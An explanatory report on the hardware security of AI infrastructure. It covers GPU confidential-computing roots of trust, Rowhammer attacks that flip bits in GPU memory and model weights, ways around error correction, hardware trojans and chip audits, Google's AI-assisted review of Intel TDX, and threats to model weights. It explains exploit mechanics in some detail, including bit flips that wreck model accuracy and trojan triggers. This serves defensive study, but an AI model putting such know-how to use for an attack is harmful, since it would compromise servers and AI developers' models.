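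## Graphics processors: what is known of their roots of trust and memory

The graphics processors (GPUs) in an AI server hold the model weights in their own memory while they work. Each GPU has a boot ROM, keys and firmware separate from those of the main processor. NVIDIA makes most of these chips. Its confidential mode, meant to protect code and data on the GPU from the server's operator, first appeared in the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100.

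NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details by intercepting communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100, then comparing it with patents and the open-source parts of the driver.

### From the boot ROM to a signed report

An H100 contains several small processors that start and supervise the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and its boot ROM verifies the signature on its firmware. Some boards also have a separate root-of-trust chip that checks the same firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. This firmware usually comes with NVIDIA's driver, so a driver update can replace it.

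At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware should result in a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Shen and Qin proposed a similar design for AMD's processors, whose keys depend only on version numbers. But anyone who extracted a Device Identity Key could certify an attestation key of their own, as TEE.fail did with Intel's equivalent.

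Before using the GPU, software in the customer's virtual machine traces the GPU's certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, which the software compares with NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware in use.

A GPU can fail attestation without having been attacked. NVIDIA warns that with some versions of its 550-series driver, a Hopper GPU could fail because it had repaired a faulty memory channel. A newer driver corrects this.

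### The dependence on the main processor

Confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. At start-up, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which an H100 derives 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The sender puts encrypted data in ordinary memory that both sides can reach, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Each channel uses a counter that changes with every message, so the receiver rejects old messages replayed by an attacker, a protection that the server's main memory lacks.

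Confidential mode also blocks most of the operator's usual access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main control area. In this mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what each of these positions does, so outsiders cannot judge whether leaving them readable is safe.

The virtual machine holds the customer's code and data before they reach the GPU, and it fully controls the GPU's settings. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore does not need to attack the GPU. StackWarp and DDRop both provide ways in, and new flaws continue to appear. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator with a stolen Intel key can also pass NVIDIA's check by using a report from another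 machine.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt this memory but instead sets aside a protected region that the host cannot read.

Physical attacks on GPU memory are harder than on a server's main memory, because there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues consider likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but less so if the attacker owns many GPUs and can afford to ruin several.

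The H100 also does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, its data has to travel between GPUs through the host in encrypted form, which is slower.

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts HBM and NVLink. The paper could not test this, because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that NVLink is encrypted. It also describes the weights as protected in GPU memory, which could mean encryption or access rules.

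| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted by the main processor | Encrypted by the main processor |
| Link between main processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access rules, no encryption | Reported as encrypted, but not independently tested |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

### What researchers could not examine

Gu and colleagues studied six data routes between the virtual machine and an H100, and found weaknesses in several. The driver encrypts the content of the commands it sends to the GPU System Processor, but not the accompanying bookkeeping data. A hostile host can see when commands arrive, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop them by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. How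 long a large transfer takes can reveal its size.

None of these findings lets the host read model weights or prompts, but Gu and colleagues could not properly examine the route that carries this data. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, handles the transfers in closed-source software, so the researchers rated the route's security as unknown and could only describe how it should work.

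The firmware inside the GPU is closed too. The researchers could not establish which small processor creates the attestation report, because NVIDIA identifies it as the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but as a different processor in its patents. Their test system also did not support confidential mode across the several GPUs that large models need.

Outsiders know more about graphics processors than they did in 2024, when *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* surveyed the field and the software for the H100's full confidential workflow was still in development. But researchers who can only watch a chip's communication cannot rule out a mistake in its boot ROM.

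### The Tegra X1 boot ROM flaw

In April 2018, researchers published CVE-2018-6242, a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. The boot ROM has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB. When the connected computer requested a two-byte status message, the boot ROM copied as many bytes as the computer requested, up to 65,535. The extra bytes overwrote the stack, including the address of the instructions to run next, so an attacker could run their own code without a valid signature. NVIDIA corrected later chips but could not change the boot ROM in chips it had already supplied.

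The Tegra X1 flaw is weak evidence about data-centre GPUs. The Tegra X1 is a mobile chip with different start-up code, and the attack needed a USB connection and a restart in recovery mode. The H100's boot ROM runs on a different type of processor, and the Tegra attack gives no way into it. The case shows only that NVIDIA once missed a simple error when checking code that it could not correct later.

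### How Rowhammer changes memory

GPU memory has a better documented weakness, called Rowhammer, which an attacker can exploit just by running a program. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which makes cells in nearby rows lose a little charge. The chip regularly refreshes every row to restore the charge, but if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Researchers first described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

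The attacker never writes to the affected row, so the usual access rules do not prevent the attack. The weakness is in the memory cells, so an update can only make it harder to exploit.

Many memory chips have a defence that tracks frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows at once, so an attacker can activate decoy rows until some rows go untracked.

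### GPUHammer: eight wrong bits

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that has 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory and that some cloud companies also rent out. Its memory chips could track 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip), so the attack worked only when it used at least 17 rows. After about 30 hours of testing per bank, the researchers had flipped eight bits across four banks.

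Changing a single bit can ruin a model if the bit is in the right place. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for an exponent that sets the number's size. Changing the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such change reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to 0.02%, and four other models failed in the same way. Changes to less important bits had almost no effect.

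The attacker's and victim's programs had to take turns on the same GPU. The attacker first found a faulty location in their own memory, then released it when the victim's model would take it over. The attacker could not choose exactly which weight would end up there, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy the model's accuracy.

An owner would probably notice a model that gets nearly every answer wrong, so a hidden change in behaviour would be more worrying. Researchers have planted backdoors in models by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory, but GPUHammer did not demonstrate this on a GPU.

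The attack worked only with error correction (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair a single wrong bit. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory, and it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and for a year ECC stopped the known attacks.

### From one wrong bit to the whole server

In 2026, researchers attacked the GPU's page tables instead of model weights. By changing a bit in a page table, an attacker can point their own program at memory that belongs to someone else. Two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used this to reach the main processor's memory and take over the whole machine.

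Both attacks require the server's IOMMU, which filters devices' access to memory, to be turned off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that this is the default BIOS setting. A third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. According to The Hacker News (2026), it first gains control of GPU memory, then exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver to get administrator rights on the server. NVIDIA can fix the driver bugs, but the memory cells remain vulnerable.

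These attacks changed few bits because they activated the decoy rows as often as the rows beside the target. GPUs also combine repeated requests for the same row, so extra requests do not necessarily activate it more often. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to spread out the requests so that the GPU carries out each one separately. They also found that the memory chips apply their defence only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, and timed the attack accordingly. The table compares their results on the A6000 with those of earlier attacks.

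| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte, with ECC off |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

On another card, the A5000, GPUThor changed about 378,000 bits per gigabyte. With so many errors, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC.

### Why error correction fails

A toy version of ECC stores a single bit, 1, as four copies, 1111. The memory corrects an error by taking the majority.

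| Wrong bits | Stored copies | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0111 | Corrects the value to 1 |
| Two | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot correct it |
| Three | 0001 | "Corrects" the value to 0, which is wrong |

The A6000 uses a more efficient code, with one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, but it has the same limits. In four memory banks with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value.

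Detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU, so an attacker can use these errors to interrupt other people's work. After nine such errors in one memory bank, in less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

With either kind of error, an ordinary program can also gain administrator rights on the server. The attack using silent errors works even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU lets programs continue for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for the attack if the IOMMU is off. The attacker needs about four days to find suitable bits, then less than two minutes to use them.

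The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeats ECC on four types of card, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. They rented the other three types from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, which left those cards open to the simpler version of the attack.

NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, says that the attack has no CVE number and that Rowhammer is not specific to NVIDIA. Turning on ECC is still worthwhile because it stops the easier attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A lasting fix would need memory with stronger defences, such as a separate activation count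 for each row.

### High-bandwidth memory

Most large AI models run on GPUs with HBM, and none of these attacks has flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor on an A30. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards without HBM, including the L4 and L40 data-centre cards.

These failures don't prove that HBM is safe. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) tested six HBM2 chips directly and changed bits in all of them. It also found an undocumented defence in one chip and showed that an attacker could reliably defeat it. An attacker who can only run programs on a GPU has less control over the memory than researchers with test equipment, so the memory may have the weakness even if that attacker can't exploit it.

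The H100 and Blackwell GPUs use newer HBM with error correction inside the memory chips. This correction could hide single errors from both attackers and researchers, but several errors close together might still escape correction. Neither GPU team reported a test on these chips.

Confidential mode gives some further protection because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine. An attacker in another virtual machine therefore can't run a program on the same GPU, which the known attacks on other customers' data require.

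### Accelerators from other makers

Outsiders have published much less about Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's data-centre accelerators. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's GPU technology as the only accelerator TEE entering large-scale use. Google has since announced a confidential TPU system, but judging its security would still require an independent study of the chip's boot ROM, keys and firmware.

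Such a study would be difficult for an ordinary customer. Gu and colleagues controlled the server's hypervisor, so they could read the memory shared by the virtual machine and the GPU. Google and Amazon offer their accelerators mainly as cloud services, where the customer does not control the host. Independent researchers would probably need the companies' permission to repeat this work.

Researchers can at least buy AMD's accelerators. In November 2026, Kovacs reported that AMD had disclosed numerous flaws in its graphics products. These products include cards for ordinary PCs, so the number of flaws is weak evidence about the security of AMD's AI accelerators. The lack of published attacks on TPUs or Trainium is equally weak evidence that those chips are secure, because few outsiders have been able to examine them.

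## Why chips and firmware are hard to audit

A thorough audit of a chip must show that the design has no serious mistakes and that the factory built exactly that design. Outsiders can seldom check either, because makers keep their designs secret and often encrypt the firmware, and examining such small circuits closely usually destroys the chip. Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed for years, as the EntrySign flaw did from the first Zen processors in 2017 until 2024.

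### Code that outsiders cannot read

Kollenda's group needed an electron microscope to read the factory microcode of AMD's Zen 1, and it still has only limited tools for processors after Zen 2.

In 2020, Ermolov, Goryachy and their colleague Dmitry Sklyarov used a security flaw to obtain the unencrypted microcode of the Atom cores in Intel's Apollo Lake chips. They started with old management engine firmware that still had one of the flaws Intel patched in 2017. This gave them control of the engine, which they used to unlock a debug level that Intel reserves for its own engineers. They could then read the microcode out of the core, but they had no manual for it and had to work out the instruction format themselves.

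They found that the code contained the key that decrypts Intel's microcode updates for these chips, so outsiders can now see what an update changes. The key does not let anyone forge an update, because the processor also checks Intel's signature. In 2021, the group reported two undocumented instructions that read and write the core's internal state but work only while the debug level is unlocked.

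This work depended on a flaw unrelated to microcode and on specialists who had already studied the engine for years. The same method fails on a chip whose debug access is secure, so outsiders tend to know most about the chips whose protection has already failed.

Makers have a reason to encrypt updates besides protecting trade secrets. An attacker who can compare an update with the previous version can find the flaw it fixes and attack machines that don't have the update yet. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, writes that AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting bugs in closed-source software. But owners who cannot read an update cannot judge whether it solves the problem. AMD's 2021 bulletin on the Milan loader gave no technical details, and outsiders learned only in 2026 how much the fix had left vulnerable.

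### The hidden mode in VIA's C3

An auditor can also miss a feature because nobody outside the company knows to look for it. In August 2018, Christopher Domas showed that VIA's C3, a low-power processor from the early 2000s, had a second instruction set whose instructions can ignore privilege checks. Normally only the operating system's kernel can enable it, by setting one bit in a control register, but on some machines the bit was already set, so any program could take control.

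Domas found his first clues in patents. A 32-bit instruction has about 4.3 billion possible forms, too many to examine by hand, so he set up seven small computers to try instructions automatically and record what each instruction changed. From the results, he worked out enough of the hidden instruction set to give an ordinary program the kernel's privileges.

He called the feature a backdoor, which is debatable. In its datasheet, VIA had mentioned an alternate instruction set for testing and debugging, noted that it could bypass privilege checks, and told readers to ask the company for details. The case is therefore good evidence that a dangerous feature can go almost unnoticed for 15 years, though only weak evidence of bad intent. StackWarp, which relies on an undocumented control bit, shows that current server processors have such features too.

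### A trojan made from a capacitor

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Most companies that design chips have another company manufacture them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single factory employee, or someone who intercepts the design files, could therefore alter a circuit without the designer's knowledge.

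The A2 design, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2016, shows how small a malicious change to a chip can be. Its main part is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, connected to a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1. Each switch adds some charge, which then leaks away. If the wire switches often enough, the capacitor fills up and forces one bit in the processor to a new value, which could be the bit that records whether a program has kernel privileges.

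Suppose each time the wire switches it adds 3 units of charge, 1 unit leaks away every clock cycle, and the trojan acts at 20 units. If a program switches the wire every cycle, the charge grows by 2 units per cycle and sets off the trojan after 10 cycles. If it switches the wire only every fourth cycle, 4 units can leak away for every 3 added, so the charge never builds up.

Yang's team triggered the trojan from a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs hardly ever do many times in a row. They had a processor manufactured with the trojan inside and confirmed that it worked. A range of normal test programs did not set it off.

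A maker's tests before sale would probably miss the trojan too, because they would have to produce the behaviour that triggers it by chance. Even a simpler trojan that waits for one particular 64-bit number is hard to find this way, since trying every such number at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

*T-TER* (2019) proposes a defence in which the wires around a chip's critical wires are laid out so that tampering leaves visible evidence, but someone still has to open the chip and look for it.

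### Four chips and their design files

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations. Smaller numbers mean newer technology and smaller circuits. One member of the team had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so they had the original files, which chip makers rarely share.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how researchers searched for differences between chips and their design files. Because they could not add trojans to finished chips, one researcher changed the files, and his colleagues looked for the changes without knowing what or where they were. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell, a small standard circuit that carries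 out one logical operation, with the design.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

Of the 40 changes, 24 replaced one kind of cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 by analysing the same images with a new method that compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell.

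| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it wrongly classified bright spots in the images as connections. The computing takes only about a day on a laptop for the 28-nanometre chip. Preparing the chips, taking good images and obtaining the design files are much harder.

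False alarms would become a problem on a large processor. At the 2023 rate of about one per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 of them. At one minute each, an analyst would need about 5,500 hours to check them all.

### Cells that look the same

The 2023 experiment chose cells at random, which a careful attacker would not do. Dorschel and colleagues searched the four chips' cell libraries for cells that do different things but look alike. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as XOR, which gives 1 if its inputs differ, and XNOR, which gives 1 if they are equal. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs had identical patterns of connections, so the two cells in each pair would look the same even in perfect images of this kind.

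The researchers then designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks privileges always allow access, with no change to the wiring. The researchers did not manufacture these chips, and they admit that the backdoor would become obvious as soon as a program used a forbidden resource. A trojan that stays inactive until an attacker triggers it would need more swaps.

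Puschner's team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would close the gap at 28 nanometres. The later work suggests that these would only partly help, because the cells are too similar. Some microscope methods can reveal differences in the silicon's chemical treatment, but applying them to a whole chip would be expensive.

Designers can defend against such swaps by leaving look-alike cells out of their designs. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, the 28-nanometre design grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Customers have to rely on the designer to exclude them. AI processors also use much newer technology than any of the four chips, and the researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as circuits shrink. They examined only one library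 at 28 nanometres and none below, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

### What a destroyed sample reveals about other chips

Examining a chip this way destroys it, so the chips that go into servers are ones nobody has examined. How much one sample reveals about the rest depends on where the attacker made the change. Factories print circuits using masks, and every chip printed from an altered mask has the trojan, so one sample could be enough. But an attacker might use the altered mask for only part of the production, or swap chips during delivery.

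If a fraction f of the chips is altered and an auditor examines n of them at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 processors, 100 of them have been altered, and examining a processor destroys it. Examining ten gives a 10% chance of finding an altered one, and the company would have to examine about 300 to reach 95%. At $30,000 each, that would cost $9 million. If the attacker altered only one processor, examining 300 would give a 3% chance of finding it. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every altered processor examined.

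### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

Outsiders can learn much more if the maker helps. Google, which rents out virtual machines protected by TDX, has twice reviewed TDX with Intel's cooperation. In the first review, Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud examined source code for version 1.0 before its release and found ten confirmed vulnerabilities. Most were logic errors, and one could have compromised TDX and every virtual machine it protected, SecurityWeek reported. Intel dealt with all ten before the processors went into production.

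The second review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and covered version 1.5, which added 34,862 lines of code. The reviewers had source code, documentation and advice from Intel, and this time they also had a machine to test their ideas on. The work took five months, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

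The team found five vulnerabilities. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* adds that Google flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Version 1.5 was already in use, and an earlier joint review by Microsoft and Intel had missed these flaws.

The most serious one, CVE-2025-30513, concerned moving a running virtual machine to another server. The receiving server's TDX module imports the machine's settings and checks that debugging is off. But the host could interrupt the import and turn debugging on with a different command, meant for creating new machines. When the import resumed, the module did not check the setting again, so the host could read all of the machine's memory. The flaw lies in how the two commands interact, so a reviewer who studies each command separately can easily miss it.

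Intel fixed all five flaws. The debugging flaw affected only virtual machines whose owners had allowed the operator to move them, and a customer can see this setting in the attestation report.

Even with Intel's help, the reviewers did not cover everything that customers have to trust:

- They had no source code for MCHECK, which checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts. Swidowski and colleagues call it "undocumented, closed source, and complex".
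- They left out the SGX program that signs TDX attestation reports.
- They did not review the software that supervises moves between servers, because it was not ready.
- They excluded attacks that reveal which parts of memory a virtual machine uses.

The reviewers were examining firmware, so they would not have found the weaknesses in memory encryption behind TEE.fail and DDRop. Their review is good evidence that specialists have searched the TDX module thoroughly, but it doesn't establish whether TDX as a whole is secure. The module also keeps changing. Nine months later, Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software.

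Swidowski and colleagues recommend letting operators switch off features they don't use and recording this in the attestation report. At present, a flaw in such a feature can endanger customers who never wanted the feature. With this option, a customer could also rely on the module without waiting for someone to audit every new function.

### What AI tools added

For the 2026 review, the researchers asked Google's Gemini to look for places in the TDX module's code that might allow a Spectre attack. Gemini worked through 97 interfaces in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others were harmless or concerned memory the host could already read. After three days of checking, the researchers had 16 plausible cases.

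| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already protected by Intel | 9 |
| New, and accepted by Intel as affecting security | 5 |
| Not exploitable on current hardware | 2 |

Only five of the reports, or one in 40, were new problems, but they led to three of the review's five vulnerabilities. Reading 97 interfaces closely by hand would almost certainly have taken longer than three days.

Gemini was less useful for other kinds of bugs. It sometimes missed a check directly before the line it reported, and its wrong reports often looked convincing, so checking them took most of the effort. It also lacked information about the hardware. The researchers tried to exploit one of the last two cases and failed, and Intel then confirmed that its processors stop guessing ahead at that point, which an outsider with only the source code could not have been sure of.

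The team used models from 2025, and newer ones may need less checking. AI has already sharply raised the number of known flaws in ordinary software. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed almost 1,100 flaws in November 2026, up from about 100 a month a year earlier, and that the company credits AI for much of the increase.

There is much less evidence that AI can help audit hardware. In the TDX review, Gemini worked with source code that Intel supplied. AI may speed up audits of firmware that people can already read, but it cannot read an encrypted update without the key or inspect a circuit that nobody has photographed.

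### What 200 vulnerabilities mean

In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Kovacs reports that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. The total roughly indicates how much work owners have to do, but it is a poor measure of how secure the processors are.

The number of reported flaws rises when more people search for them. According to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), 114% more flaws had been reported in 2026 than in all of 2025. Most of the affected code was probably no worse than the year before, but AI had made its flaws easier to find. Similarly, a low count can mean only that few people have looked, as with Google's and Amazon's accelerators.

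Chipmakers also decide what to count as a vulnerability. Intel recorded Gemini's five new cases as three vulnerabilities because some had the same cause, and Google's 35 other findings did not add to the total. Intel assigned no CVE numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM, and GPUThor has none either. Comparing processors by CVE count therefore misses some of the flaws that no update can remove.

Intel (2026) compares itself favourably with AMD, claiming that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. AMD's firmware may have more flaws, but researchers may also have studied it more closely, or AMD may publish more of what it finds.

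A count of flaws also doesn't show how many of them attackers use. Krebs on Security quotes an estimate of 95,000 vulnerabilities across all makers in 2026, of which CISA had added 217, about 0.2%, to its catalogue of exploited flaws. That low share is less reassuring for processors than for ordinary software, because an attack through forged microcode may leave nothing for an investigator to find.

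Owners would learn more from knowing which of the 200 flaws an attacker can exploit with the kind of access owners fear most, and which of those flaws have no fix.

### Open roots of trust

One answer to secret designs is to publish at least the design of the root of trust, the component that every later check depends on. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a design for a separate root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a block that chipmakers build into larger chips to measure firmware and support attestation. Anyone can read the circuit descriptions and firmware of both.

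Publishing a boot ROM's code lets outsiders look for mistakes before the factory makes them permanent. If AMD's microcode check had been open, someone familiar with NIST's example key might have recognised it there years before Google did. But people can overlook mistakes in public code too, as the OpenBMC login flaw showed. Caliptra also opens only one block of the chip, so the rest of the processor and its microcode can stay secret.

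Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the delivered chip matches it. OpenTitan uses the same Ibex core that Dorschel and colleagues altered. They made their change in the layout, the detailed drawing that a factory receives, so a reader of the public source code would not see it. To compare a chip with its design, a buyer would need that layout, which usually contains the factory's confidential cell designs. Even an exact match would not show whether someone at the factory had copied the secret keys in the fuses.

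### Imaging without destroying the chip

If auditors could look inside a chip without damaging it, they could check every chip they intend to use. Dorschel and colleagues describe two approaches, both still far from making this possible. X-ray imaging can show fine detail, but so far it has needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon and needs much simpler equipment, but it produces less sharp images. The images might reveal the wrong chip or a large added circuit, but probably not two swapped cells.

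These methods also need a trustworthy layout to compare the chip with. They cannot reveal a mistake in the design itself, because the chip would match the layout.

### Monitors between chiplets

Another approach is to accept that some parts may be malicious and restrict what they can do. Many large processors consist of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, mounted on a shared silicon base. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, propose building monitors into that base. Chiplets can reach each other and the shared memory only through the base, so the monitors can check each request against a list of permissions and block any that the list does not allow.

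A second kind of monitor checks the messages that keep the chiplets' caches consistent. These messages bypass the usual memory permissions, so a malicious chiplet could use them to overwrite data it isn't allowed to change. In a 64-core design, checking them slowed programs by about 4% on average.

The base has to come from a factory the buyer trusts. Such a factory is easier to find because the base can use older 65- or 90-nanometre technology, which more factories offer. An auditor could also inspect a sample with the method that found every planted change at those sizes, provided the designer avoided look-alike cells and supplied the layout.

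Williams and colleagues are reviewing their own designs and leave secure start-up to future work. Today, one company usually designs all the chiplets in a processor, and it would have to agree to let someone else's base supervise them. The monitors also cover only the traffic between chiplets. If a trojan such as A2 gave a program the kernel's privileges inside one chiplet, they would not detect it as long as the chiplet requested only memory it was allowed to use.

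## Protecting model weights and user data on flawed hardware

AI developers run valuable models on processors that neither they nor their customers can fully inspect. How much a flaw in that hardware matters depends on what the attacker wants, what access they have, and whether they have an easier way in.

### What an attacker can take

An attacker can steal a developer's model weights and training data, or alter the data, code or numbers in a training run so that the finished model behaves differently. An attacker can also steal customers' prompts and the model's answers, which may contain medical records or source code.

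The table shows a likely route for each kind of attacker.

| At risk | Remote intruder | Cloud operator | Insider with brief physical access | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stolen staff credentials | Reads an ordinary virtual machine's memory; needs a flaw to get past a TEE | Takes an unencrypted disk; needs a flaw to read encrypted memory | Malicious software update |
| Prompts and answers | Break-in to the AI service's own systems | Same as for weights | Same as for weights | Logging software that copies them |
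| Training data | Stolen credentials | Reads unencrypted storage | Takes an unencrypted disk | Already has the data it supplied |
| Integrity of a training run | Alters code or data with stolen credentials | Alters an ordinary virtual machine; needs a flaw to get past a TEE | Plugs in a malicious device | Poisoned data or software, or an altered chip |

Most of these routes don't need a hardware flaw. Hardware flaws matter most when the attacker is the cloud operator, because a TEE may be the only protection against it.

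The US research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing a data centre by military force. One of its examples is the break-in at the password manager company LastPass. The attackers started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions leaks of Meta and Mistral models, neither of which is known to have involved a hardware flaw.

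An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by sending it many questions through an ordinary customer account and training another model on the answers.

Prompts are even easier to reach, because the company that runs an ordinary AI service can read them all. If that company rents its servers, the cloud host can also examine the virtual machine's memory or analyse its network traffic, as *OpenPcc* (2026) points out. Training data is hard to keep exclusive because developers collect much of it from public websites or buy it from companies that also sell to others.

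A training run can go wrong even on flawless hardware. In December 2022, attackers compromised a component used by PyTorch, a popular AI software library. Attestation does not reveal whether training data is poisoned, and it usually covers only a virtual machine's starting contents. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who exploits a bug in the running software could replace the weights or send a customer's request to a smaller, cheaper model.

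The EVOLVE system checks a program's writes to memory as the program runs, then produces signed evidence of whether the requested model alone produced the answer. Requests took about 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with simple neural networks. The researchers have not shown how much it would slow a large language model. EVOLVE also relies on the processor's attestation, so an attacker with a leaked attestation key could forge its evidence too.

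### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for protecting weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with copies monitored |
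| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal checks of key hardware; eight independent layers |

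The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting no more than a few dozen.

Many experts independently recommended confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect data during processing. RAND called it feasible in the near term but not ready for production as of mid-2024.

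Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) summarises RAND's requirements for a TEE at SL4 and SL5. The TEE has to withstand physical attacks, generate and keep the weights' encryption key inside itself, and run only code that reviewers have checked and signed. The bus attacks showed that Intel's and AMD's server TEEs do not withstand physical attacks on their own, so a developer that wants to reach SL4 with them has to prevent those attacks by other means.

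### How private AI services use attestation

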